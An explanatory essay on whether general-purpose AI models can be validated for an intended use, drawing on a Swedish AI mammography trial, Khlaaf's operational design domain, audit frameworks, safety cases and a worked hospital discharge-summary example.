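# Whether general-purpose AI models can have a validated intended use

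## What intended use, validation and general-purpose models are

A product's intended use is what its maker says it is for, including who should use it, on whom and under what conditions. Safety regulation relies heavily on this statement. A company that wants to sell a heart monitor first says what the monitor is for, then shows with evidence that it is safe and works for that use, which engineers and regulators call validation.

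General-purpose models, also called foundation models, are AI models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The best known are the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Makers of general-purpose models sell them for drafting letters, writing software, summarising medical records and nearly anything else a customer can describe in words. People disagree about whether such a model can have an intended use in the ordinary sense, and about what to validate if it cannot.

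### The basic terms

Under the standard definition of validation, a product can be validated only for a particular use. *AI RMF 1.0*, a risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows the quality standard ISO 9000 in defining validation as confirming, through objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application".

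Verification is narrower than validation. It shows that a product meets its written specification, but the specification may be the wrong one. A program can mark every suspicious spot on an X-ray that its specification requires and still not help patients. Something similar happened in breast screening before the current AI tools. When radiologists tried older detection software, false positives and costs rose, and using the software in screening could not be justified, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*.

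Under US law, a product's intended use is the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Their words, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can be evidence of that intent, according to *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents.

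The same article defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use that departs from the intended purpose but may well result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's policy forbids customers to filter job applications with its office assistant, Copilot, but someone at a company uses it to sift CVs anyway.

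Out-of-context use is the use of a product for a task, by a user or in a setting for which nobody validated it. Unlike misuse, it depends on the validation evidence rather than the maker's statement. The CV-sifting is probably both misuse and out-of-context use. But if a maker advertises a use that it never tested, a customer who follows the advertisement is using the product out of context without misusing it.

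Engineers of self-driving cars specify the conditions under which an automated system should work properly in more detail than most engineers do, and call these conditions its operational design domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general, and gave the example of a car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather. Such a car may not be safe on city roads or in bad weather.

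### Model, product and deployment

People often say "the model" for several things at once, and much of the disagreement about validation turns on which of them they mean.

Strictly, a model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and a product adds other parts around it. Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI*, a New Zealand fact sheet on the EU rules, explains that EU law also distinguishes a general-purpose model from a "system", which adds components such as hardware, software and a user interface. The FDA points out that the same foundation model could be used in both a program that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. The companies that build such products usually did not train the model and may have trouble finding out what data it was trained on.

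A deployment is a model set up for particular users and tasks, together with its instructions, data sources, filters, interface and human procedures. For example, one hospital might buy a medical chatbot, connect it to patient records and tell its doctors to check every answer. A second hospital might buy the same chatbot and let patients use it at night with nobody checking. Both use the same model and product, but a wrong answer is far more likely to hurt someone at the second hospital.

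### Validation when the use is narrow

Validating a narrow use follows an established routine. Investigators specify the task, users, population and conditions, and decide before testing what result will count as good enough (the acceptance criterion). They then test on a sample that represents the population and conditions, and compare the result with current practice.

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening is a full-scale example of the routine. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden, where breast radiologists are in short supply. Lång and colleagues tested whether software could safely take over some of the sorting. The software, Transpara version 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that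 scored 8 or higher, but the radiologists saw these marks only after first looking at the images without them. The radiologists still decided which women to call back.

The users were 16 breast radiologists at a single unit in Malmö, 14 of them with more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. The population was women aged 40 to 80 who were eligible for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, with no exclusions. Of the first 80,160 women, 127 declined. All the images came from one type of X-ray machine. After each woman's images were in the system, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

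One of the two acceptance criteria was a minimum cancer detection rate, set for safety. Once the trial had included 80,000 women, the researchers would check whether AI-supported reading was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and they could halt the trial if it was not. AI-supported reading found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for standard reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

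The trial's main criterion was how many interval cancers occurred, meaning cancers found after a clear screening and before the next one. Counting only the tumours found at screening can make a test look better than it is, because some of the extra tumours might never have harmed the patient. This was a non-inferiority trial, so the new procedure could be worse by up to a set margin, which was 20% more interval cancers.

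*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results, which cover 105,915 of the 105,934 women in the trial. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, or 12% fewer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end is just under the limit of 1.20, so the procedure passed. The interval also includes 1, so the 12% drop was not statistically significant and the trial did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was clearly higher with AI support, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly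 cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

A screening programme that now reads everything twice has strong evidence for switching to the Malmö procedure if it has the same software version, the same type of machine and experienced radiologists. In the terms above, the trial validated a deployment, so the evidence applies to the whole procedure, including the separate worklists, the rule about who may read alone, and the instruction to call back the women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false.

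The trial does not support much beyond that. When Lång and colleagues published their safety analysis, no prospective screening study had tested AI on tomosynthesis, another type of breast scan. The trial also does not support reading without a radiologist, because a radiologist read every examination. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, named further limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The trial took place in one country's health system, with readers of moderate to high experience, and it collected no data on race or ethnicity. These are all doubts about external validity, which is whether a result holds under conditions other than those of the test.

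Even a software update raises the question of validation again. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared version 1.7 with the newer version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, while the share for interval cancers hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%). This looks like an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader, and the trial did not test that split. Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms to rerun them with later versions, and they wanted any clinic that adopts such software to keep checking how it performs, which is usually called postmarket monitoring.

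Researchers in the field treat each new role for the software as a new question. ScreenTrustCAD, another trial, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists and as the only reader, and found neither arrangement inferior for detecting cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of this literature, pools the Swedish trial with ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions. England is now running its own trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

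### How much a clean test record proves

Some validations don't need a randomised trial. Often the tester runs a system many times and counts the failures, hoping to find none. If there are none, how much does that prove about the system?

If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how large *p* can be before a clean run becomes surprising, we can set this chance to a low value, such as 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

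By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in *n* independent, representative tests, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. So 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim that the rate is under 0.1%. A system that failed once in 1,000 cases would pass all 3,000 tests only about one time in twenty. Showing that the rate is under one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

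The test cases need to be both independent and representative. Three thousand questions that are light rewordings of thirty questions may carry little more information than the thirty. A representative sample matches the mix of cases in real use, so rare cases stay rare in it. If 1% of real patients are children, a sample of 3,000 has about 30 children, and finding no errors in those 30 cases only supports a claim that the error rate for children is under 10%.

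Comparing two procedures takes far more cases than bounding one failure rate, at least when the bad outcome is rare. The Swedish researchers calculated that they needed 100,000 women to have an 80% chance of showing that AI support stayed within their 20% margin.

### What is different about a general-purpose model

The software in the Malmö trial took in mammograms and returned a score and some marks. It was built to do only this and could not, for example, answer a question about a rash, so the trial could cover its range of uses.

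A general-purpose model accepts free text and often images and sound. The FDA describes a chatbot that receives laboratory values, vital signs and a patient's history in a combination that may never have come up during development. The model also generates a new output each time, which can take a product outside its stated use. The FDA gives the example of a tool that summarises a patient's visit. If the tool invents a detail, the summary may contain a diagnosis that the doctor never raised, and a note-taking product has in effect made a diagnosis.

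Training differs too. The Malmö software learned a single task, finding cancer, from more than 200,000 breast examinations. Developers of general-purpose models train them on deliberately broad collections of data, with no particular task in mind. These collections are so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them. Under the AI Act's definition, a general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different downstream systems.

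Verification gets harder along with validation. According to NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation*, formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is generally out of reach for large models, and tests of AI systems often reveal tendencies more than definite measures. In medicine, the evidence of benefit already varies by task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, distinguishes flagging findings in images from open-ended reasoning towards a diagnosis and a plan. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both image tasks supported by randomised trials.

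Validation of a general-purpose model stalls at the first step, which is to specify the task. Without a task, it is unclear who the users are, what performance would be good enough, or what a representative sample should represent. Can such a model have an intended use that somebody could validate? If not, what should people validate instead?

There are five main answers to whether a general-purpose model can have a validated intended use. Khlaaf holds that evaluating the safety of a general model is intractable without an operational design domain. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, are among those who would validate each deployment, treating the model as one part of a whole system in its setting. A third proposal is to give models a competency assessment like that of trainee doctors, with broad tests of knowledge and conduct followed by supervised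 practice. Some researchers think a model can be tested well without a stated use, for example by finding out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The fifth view is that the law should assign the model a use based on how its maker markets it and what people will foreseeably do with it.

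## The view that a model without a defined use cannot be validated

Safety engineers define a hazard as any condition that can lead to harm, and they rate its risk by combining how likely the hazard is with how severe the harm would be. Both depend on where a system runs and who relies on it. A wrong number that would only lower the grade on a school essay may kill someone if it appears on a prescription. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, built her 2023 argument on this point. Nobody had defined the conditions under which general-purpose models were supposed to work, so she concluded that their risk was "intractable, due to the sheer number of applications".

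She compares the situation with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard procedure for approving "generic" vehicles of every kind. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) repeat the comparison for military buyers in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that a commander can't tell from a model's scores on puzzles and other generic tasks how it will perform at intelligence gathering or choosing targets. According to AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*, Khlaaf was still making the case in November 2026, when she pointed WIRED's readers to established methods of risk assessment.

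A developer might reply that it already tests whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals and values people want. Khlaaf answers that alignment is a requirement, a statement of what people want a system to do, while safety is about the harm a system does to others, including when it works exactly as specified. For a self-driving car, reaching the right address is a requirement. Engineers work out separately what could go wrong on the way, such as a collision, and add safety requirements to prevent it. Khlaaf thinks developers would need this second analysis even if they wrote harmlessness into a model's goals, because complex systems with well-meant specifications still fail in unexpected ways. She seems right that testing alignment and analyzing safety are different tasks, although good alignment could lower the failure rates that the safety analysis has to estimate.

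### Khlaaf's operational design domain for AI

Khlaaf's remedy is to specify an operational design domain for AI systems, as engineers do for self-driving cars. Her version has five categories, and her sample entry concerns a skin-cancer classifier applied to a skin tone that its training data did not properly represent.

| Category | What assessors record | Entry for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
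| Application or domain | The field of use, such as law, defence or human health | Human health |
| Users and agents | End users, data subjects, owners, data labellers and any human in the loop | End user |
| Vector | The route by which harm enters or spreads, such as data, the model or the interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Race |
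| Assets | Data, computing power, money, staff and others | Data |

The harm in the classifier's case is a missed cancer. Assessors grade each hazard from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) for severity and from A (frequent) to E (improbable) for likelihood. They grade this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. They then propose ways to reduce the risk, grade it again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

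The categories also show roughly how much work a missing use creates. Khlaaf lists 17 fields of use, and taking one main entry from each of the five categories gives 108,528 combinations. Specifying the field reduces that to 6,384. Many of these won't matter for a given product, but the fields are broad. Human health, for example, covers everything from booking an appointment to reading a scan.

Even in a complete entry, the probability rating (the "B" in 2B) may be an informed guess. Khlaaf described estimating the probability of an AI failure as an open problem, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

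### Systems nobody has defined

Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres made a related argument in 2024 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for system that could do almost any intellectual task. They argued that engineers can use standard principles to evaluate a system with a specific application, but cannot appropriately test an undefined system for safety. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) quotes their judgement that the race to build AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe".

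The conclusion after "thus" does not follow, because a system that nobody can test properly could still be safe. Nobody would know whether it was, which is a good reason not to depend on it. Most of Gebru and Torres's paper traces the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement, but the point about testing doesn't depend on that history.

In a podcast recorded in December 2025, Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender credited Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others with the objection that AGI is "unscoped technology, and therefore an invalid engineering goal". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that researchers still disagree about what AGI is, so engineers have no agreed specification to test against.

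The most detailed version of this view comes from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute that has published its own method for assessing AI products. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) consider it "practically impossible" to construct an operational design domain for a general-purpose model. Engineers of self-driving cars can systematically describe the possible inputs by type of road and weather, then look for conditions in which the car performs badly. Nobody could do that for every text or picture that people might send to a general-purpose model.

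According to Mock and colleagues, a case for trusting a system consists of many pieces of evidence that together cover its task. If the tasks and fields of use are open-ended, the evidence can never be sufficient. Developers also have to trade some good properties against others. The most accurate version of a model may be less fair or harder to explain, and developers can decide which matters more only for a particular application. The stakes can differ even when the task is the same. For example, software that detects people in camera images might switch on a porch light or help drive a driverless train.

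Mock and colleagues do think that a single application can have an operational design domain, though it may be very narrow. In one of their examples, a language model reads a description of someone flipping a coin and works out which side is up. The domain includes only texts with at most two flips.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Validation is always for a particular use under particular conditions.
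2. How often a model fails, and how much harm its failures do, varies from one use to another.
3. A general-purpose model comes without a fixed list of uses or fixed shares in which those uses occur.
4. Without the list and the shares, the model has no overall risk that anyone could compare with an acceptance criterion, and testers cannot draw a representative sample.
5. Therefore nobody can validate a general-purpose model as such.

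A little arithmetic makes the fourth step exact. Let R(u) be the model's failure rate in use u, and P(u) the share of all use that u makes up. The overall failure rate is the sum over all the uses:

R = Σ P(u)R(u)

This sum has no value until somebody fixes P, the mix of uses.

Suppose a model has only two uses. It fails 1% of the time when it drafts letters and 20% of the time when it checks drug doses. If 95% of its work is letters, its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. If the work is evenly split, the rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20%, or 10.5%. With an acceptance criterion of 2%, the same model passes on the first mix and fails on the second. It stops passing once dose-checking exceeds about 5.3% of its work, which could happen just because some nurses found it useful for that task.

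A failure count also gives a clumsy letter the same weight as a wrong dose. On the 95/5 mix, dose-checking accounts for about half of the failures, but about 99% of the harm if a wrong dose does a hundred times as much harm as a clumsy letter.

The argument depends on the second premise, which is a factual claim. If a model failed 1% of the time in every use, its overall failure rate would be 1% for any mix of uses. Conditions of use can matter as much as the task. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article about military AI, points out that developers mostly test models in controlled, static settings. Such tests give little idea of what happens when people under time pressure, with a superior waiting, rely too heavily on the output.

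The overall rate can never be higher than the rate in the worst use, so a tester who knew that every use was under 2% would know that the overall rate was too, whatever the mix. This is easy to check with two uses, but with an open list the worst use may be one that nobody has thought of. The missing list of uses is therefore a deeper problem than the missing shares, which a maker can at least estimate afterwards from its usage records. Better models lower many of the R(u), but the mix stops mattering only when all of them are low enough.

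Narrow products are also used on a mix of cases. Breast-screening software may do better on some women's images than on others, so its average performance depends on who comes to be screened. The Swedish trial set its mix by inviting every eligible woman at its sites.

### What the argument leaves open

A hospital could do the same with a general-purpose model by choosing one use, deciding who the users and patients are, and testing the model on a representative sample of their cases. The five steps show only that no single validation covers all uses, not that the model can never have an intended use.

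Khlaaf accepts the weaker claim. She writes that "a risk assessment must be carried out for each intended use" of a model that will serve many fields, but she thinks insisting on evaluating every conceivable task first would be unproductive. Mock and colleagues likewise tell developers to define the task and the permitted inputs, analyse the risks, choose a model, collect suitable test data, and keep monitoring after release. People who would validate each deployment instead of the model begin with a similar premise.

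The US aviation rules that Khlaaf cites are also less strict than the comparison suggests, because they provide certificates for engines and propellers as well as whole aircraft. An engine has no passengers or route of its own, and manufacturers can fit the same type to different aircraft. The regulator can still approve the engine within stated operating limits, such as temperature and speed, and then assess the aircraft that carries it. A regulator can therefore approve a component separately if somebody can state its limits. Mock and colleagues doubt that anyone could write comparable limits for a model that accepts free text, which seems a better objection than the absence of a "generic" vehicle certificate.

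The formula also applies only to claims about averages. Whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't depend on how many people ask it to draft letters, so some researchers think they can test for such abilities without a stated use.

### Where the critics part ways

The people who make this argument propose quite different remedies. In 2023 Khlaaf mainly wanted developers and regulators to define uses. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, a submission to a US telecommunications agency, she asked for rules that largely follow those of each sector, with the most rigorous procedures for mission-critical systems. She opposed a general licence for AI because AI systems have no unique software components, and a licence broad enough to cover them would also cover a great deal of ordinary software.

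Gebru and Torres would rather engineers built "well-defined, well-scoped systems" from the start, a phrase Jaiswal quotes. They add that the push for AGI uses enormous resources, and that developers who train on very large datasets are less likely to document or understand them. These are reasons not to build such models, but they are separate from the argument about testing. The testing argument supports their conclusion only if defining a use later doesn't work, perhaps because makers or users will ignore the limits. That is a claim about how people behave, which the five steps don't establish.

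A third group would keep general-purpose models out of the most dangerous work. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) concluded that insulating military systems from commercial general-purpose models may be necessary. AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is rigorous evidence that the systems are safe enough. AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that, when the US defence department took up four commercial models, Khlaaf said they would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military work. She considers commercial models a greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes.

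This caution is partly due to how rarely safety functions are allowed to fail. Safety engineers use a scale of safety integrity levels to set how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the lowest level allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases and the highest in 0.001% to 0.01%. The imaginary dose-checker fails 20% of the time, so it would not meet even the lowest level. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that a system fails less than 0.01% of the time.

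A purpose-built model would have to meet the same thresholds, however, so they don't count against general-purpose models in particular. Khlaaf and Myers West's case against general-purpose models specifically relies on two further claims, that training a model for general tasks adds ways for it to fail and that using commercial models exposes a military to attacks through their supply chain. Both could be true even if a model's military use were perfectly defined.

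*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, describes generative AI as "highly unsuitable for weapons systems" but recommends rigorous governance and testing over outright bans.

### People and computers are general-purpose too

One objection is that we trust people with dangerous work even though they can do almost anything. Nobody asks for a complete list of a pharmacist's abilities before hiring one. But we license people for particular professions, and a pharmacist who wants to fly airliners has to qualify again, so to this extent the example supports the critics.

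It does suggest that a fairly broad examination can justify trust over a fairly broad range of work. Khlaaf and Myers West resist this for AI, arguing that its failures are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from those of people. They also reject average human performance as a safety threshold. When a person passes a pharmacology exam, we can guess a lot about what else they know, because we have long experience of which human abilities go together.

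Hanna and Bender make a similar point about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. They were criticising a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others that used tests of human mental abilities to give GPT-5 an AGI score of 57%. Bender argues that psychologists developed those tests for people, so anyone who uses them on a machine has to show again what they measure. This is a good reason to distrust human tests when they are used on models, but it doesn't rule out a broad exam for models. Somebody would first have to find out which abilities correlate in models.

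Computers are a closer comparison. A laptop can run payroll or radiotherapy planning software, and no one validates the laptop for every program it might run. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which are also general-purpose. Why should a general-purpose model need an intended use if a computer doesn't?

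Khlaaf can accept most of this, since she wants regulators to treat AI as an extension of software. In safety-critical industries, engineers already qualify software for its intended application, whatever else the computer running it could do. Mock and colleagues compare a general-purpose model to a library, which is code that programmers call from their own programs. A team that uses a library, or has a model write new code, still tests the finished application against its own specification. So people can use a general-purpose thing like a computer safely without validating it for every use, because they validate what they build on it.

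The comparison with a processor is flawed because a general-purpose model has no specification for what it should answer to each possible question. A processor has one for each basic operation, so an engineer can check that it adds two numbers correctly without knowing whether they are wages or radiation doses.

A computer needs a program before it can do anything useful, and whoever writes the program normally decides what it is for and can test it before anyone relies on it. A chatbot can be used without further programming, so the user decides what it is for. For example, a father might ask it about his daughter's fever and act on the answer, even though no one has tested the model for that use.

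## The view that each deployment should be validated instead of the model

Some products, unlike the father's chatbot, claim to be a doctor. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, tested a free blood-pressure app that has more than five million downloads and includes an "AI Doctor" running on GPT-4. A tester told it about chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, which can be signs of a blood clot in the lung. The app suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise.

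A Dutch hospital got very different results when it used GPT-4o, a later model in the same series, to summarize patients' hospital stays. Clinicians who did not know which summaries the model had written gave them about the same total scores as the doctors' summaries. The hospital had set the model a narrower task, and the readers were professionals. People who favor validating each deployment conclude that validation should test the app or the hospital tool, together with its users and procedures. The FDA also prefers to assess the finished device.

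### Safety in a setting

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, March 2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, people have to specify a context "before we can even meaningfully ask an AI safety question".

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

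This argument is about misuse, so it supports validating deployments less directly than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents. They exclude overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice from their scope, and say that studying models makes sense for understanding those harms. A hospital, unlike a phisher, also wants the model to have the context. The stronger reason to test the hospital's deployment is that the rate of errors and the harm they do depend on the records, the readers and the checks.

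Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, reject the choice between testing models and testing applications as a false one. They propose independent audits at three levels:

- A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, including its quality management and who is responsible for what.
- A model audit examines the model before anyone adapts it, including its performance, its robustness to unexpected inputs, how easily someone could extract its training data, and its truthfulness.
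- An application audit examines whether a product's purpose is legal and fits the model's known limits, and then what the product does to people, both before and after release.

Each audit informs the others. The model auditor might find that a model handles long documents badly, and the application auditor would then check whether a product that summarises long documents accounts for this weakness. Records of the product's failures go back to the model's developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer acts on them.

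Mökander and colleagues think auditors can assess a model without an intended use, though with difficulty. One way is to test it on many possible uses and weight the results, but this brings back the problem of choosing the mix of uses. They also warn that a good score on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions across 38 subjects, does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. Yet they would make governance and model audits compulsory and use application audits more selectively, nearly the reverse of what a strict supporter of validating deployments would want.

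### Safety cases

Engineers in several dangerous industries already use safety cases to combine evidence about a component with evidence about its setting. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. According to Habli and colleagues, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988. The regulator sets the goal, and the company has to argue that it has met that goal.

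Habli and colleagues' BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument is a template for such a case. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risks. The next level is an argument about the whole system, covering its hazards, its safeguards, and what happens when it leaves its intended conditions. Arguments about the models inside the system come further down. These can cover a model trained or adapted for a purpose, the dangerous abilities and safeguards of a general-purpose model, or both.

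A chain of requirements that starts from a hazard connects the levels. In one example, a model recommends doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change of dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, against 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The engineers turned the hazard into a training requirement by penalising large changes, and the figure fell to 8%. A reader of the safety case can trace the argument from the danger to the patient, through the penalty in the training formula, to the result.

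A hospital that rents a general-purpose model usually can't retrain it like this, so it has to put its safeguards in the instructions, the surrounding software or the work of the staff. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and that nobody has independently scrutinised them. Critics of safety cases also point out that there is little robust evidence that they work as regulation. After the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006, a review found that a safety case can become a paper exercise.

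### A discharge-summary tool from start to finish

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary that tells the patient's general practitioner (GP) what happened and what to do next. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used an AI tool to draft these since August 2025, according to Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). The tool uses commercially available general-purpose models. Suppose that another hospital wants to validate something similar. Its intended-use statement might read:

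> For adults leaving a general medical ward, the tool drafts the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, using only notes already in the patient's record. A doctor who treated the patient checks the draft against the record, corrects it and signs it before anyone sends it.

The exclusions are as important. The hospital rules out children, maternity patients, and records too long for the model to read in one go. The tool may not suggest a diagnosis that no doctor recorded, and it has no box where doctors could ask it anything else. According to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the minutes of an advisory group, the London tool leaves three parts to doctors: the explanation of medication changes, the record of what staff told the patient, and the advice on when to seek help. The hospital copies these exclusions because mistakes in these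 parts could lead directly to harm at home.

Trials of similar tools can help the hospital list hazards. At Stanford, 11 hospital doctors used a tool built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks. They gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented statements in 2%, according to Stanford University (2026). One doctor thought a draft was likely to cause moderate harm. The draft said the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the nine-day treatment was complete and the tablets were to prevent an unrelated problem. Independent reviewers later judged that this draft posed no risk. Because experts can disagree about what counts as a serious omission, the hospital should write down its definition before testing.

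The hospital then gives each hazard a safeguard and an acceptance criterion. The numbers here are invented.

| Hazard | Safeguard | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The draft omits an important fact | The doctor compares it with the record | Serious omissions in signed letters are less than 1 percentage point more common than in letters doctors write alone |
| The draft describes something that never happened | Each sentence links to the note behind it | No serious invention in 3,000 signed letters |
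| The draft repeats a diagnosis that doctors later ruled out | The software supplies notes in date order | Same limit as for omissions |
| The draft mixes up two patients | The software opens one record at a time | No case in testing, and any later case stops the tool |
| The doctor signs without checking | The hospital monitors reviewing times and edits | Doctors catch at least 90% of errors planted in practice drafts |

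The criterion for omissions is relative because doctors leave things out too. By the rule of three, meeting the criterion for inventions supports a claim that fewer than one signed letter in 1,000 contains a serious invention.

How many letters does the comparison of omissions need? Let *p* be the rate of serious omissions in doctors' own letters and *m* the margin. For a test with a 2.5% chance of passing a tool that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is just as good as the doctors, the number of letters in each group is roughly

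*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

If *p* is 2% and *m* is 1 percentage point, *n* is about 3,070. That is a lot of work for one section of one document, and having to repeat it for every use is a serious problem for this view.

The sample should consist of consecutive discharges, including nights, weekends and the winter rush, with the doctors who normally write the letters. Developers often test on much less. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a tool from another London trust whose developers chose 52 hospital stays for their variety and kept nine for the final test. Variety helps find faults, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Even nine perfect summaries from a representative sample would be compatible with a failure rate of about 28%.

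Finding enough letters is easier than checking them against the records. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) offers a partial solution. Clinicians list the key facts for each patient, and a jury of AI models checks whether the summary contains them. The jury's agreement with a majority vote of seven doctors was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. This method is well suited to catching omissions, but it could easily miss an invented procedure because it only checks for the listed facts.

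### The doctor as part of the system

Validation here applies to the signed letter, so it also requires evidence of how well doctors check the drafts. Let *d* be the share of drafts with a serious error and *c* the share of those errors that doctors catch. If doctors add no errors of their own, the share of signed letters with a serious error is *d*(1 − *c*).

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 50 emergency-department drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from this draft removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. Taken at face value, the share of drafts with such an error (*d*) is 2% and the share of those errors that doctors catch (*c*) is five-sixths, so about 0.33% of signed letters would contain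 one, but one error and six doctors are far too few for a reliable estimate.

The formula shows why a better model may not make the deployment safer. If a new model halves *d* to 1%, but doctors who rarely see a mistake start to skim and *c* falls to a half, the share of signed letters with an error rises to 0.5%. In the NHS meeting, a member from the Office of the National Data Guardian, which advises on patient data, raised the risk that familiarity would reduce scrutiny. NHS England's programme team acknowledged it and plans to audit samples over time and add controls where reviewing times or editing habits look unsafe.

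The rules for changing the tool should therefore cover the people as well as the software. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes how NHS England tried out change plans written in advance for a summarising tool. The team considered whether such a plan could cover new instructions to the model or a new version of it, such as a move from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.6. A key condition was that every change keep the tool within its intended use.

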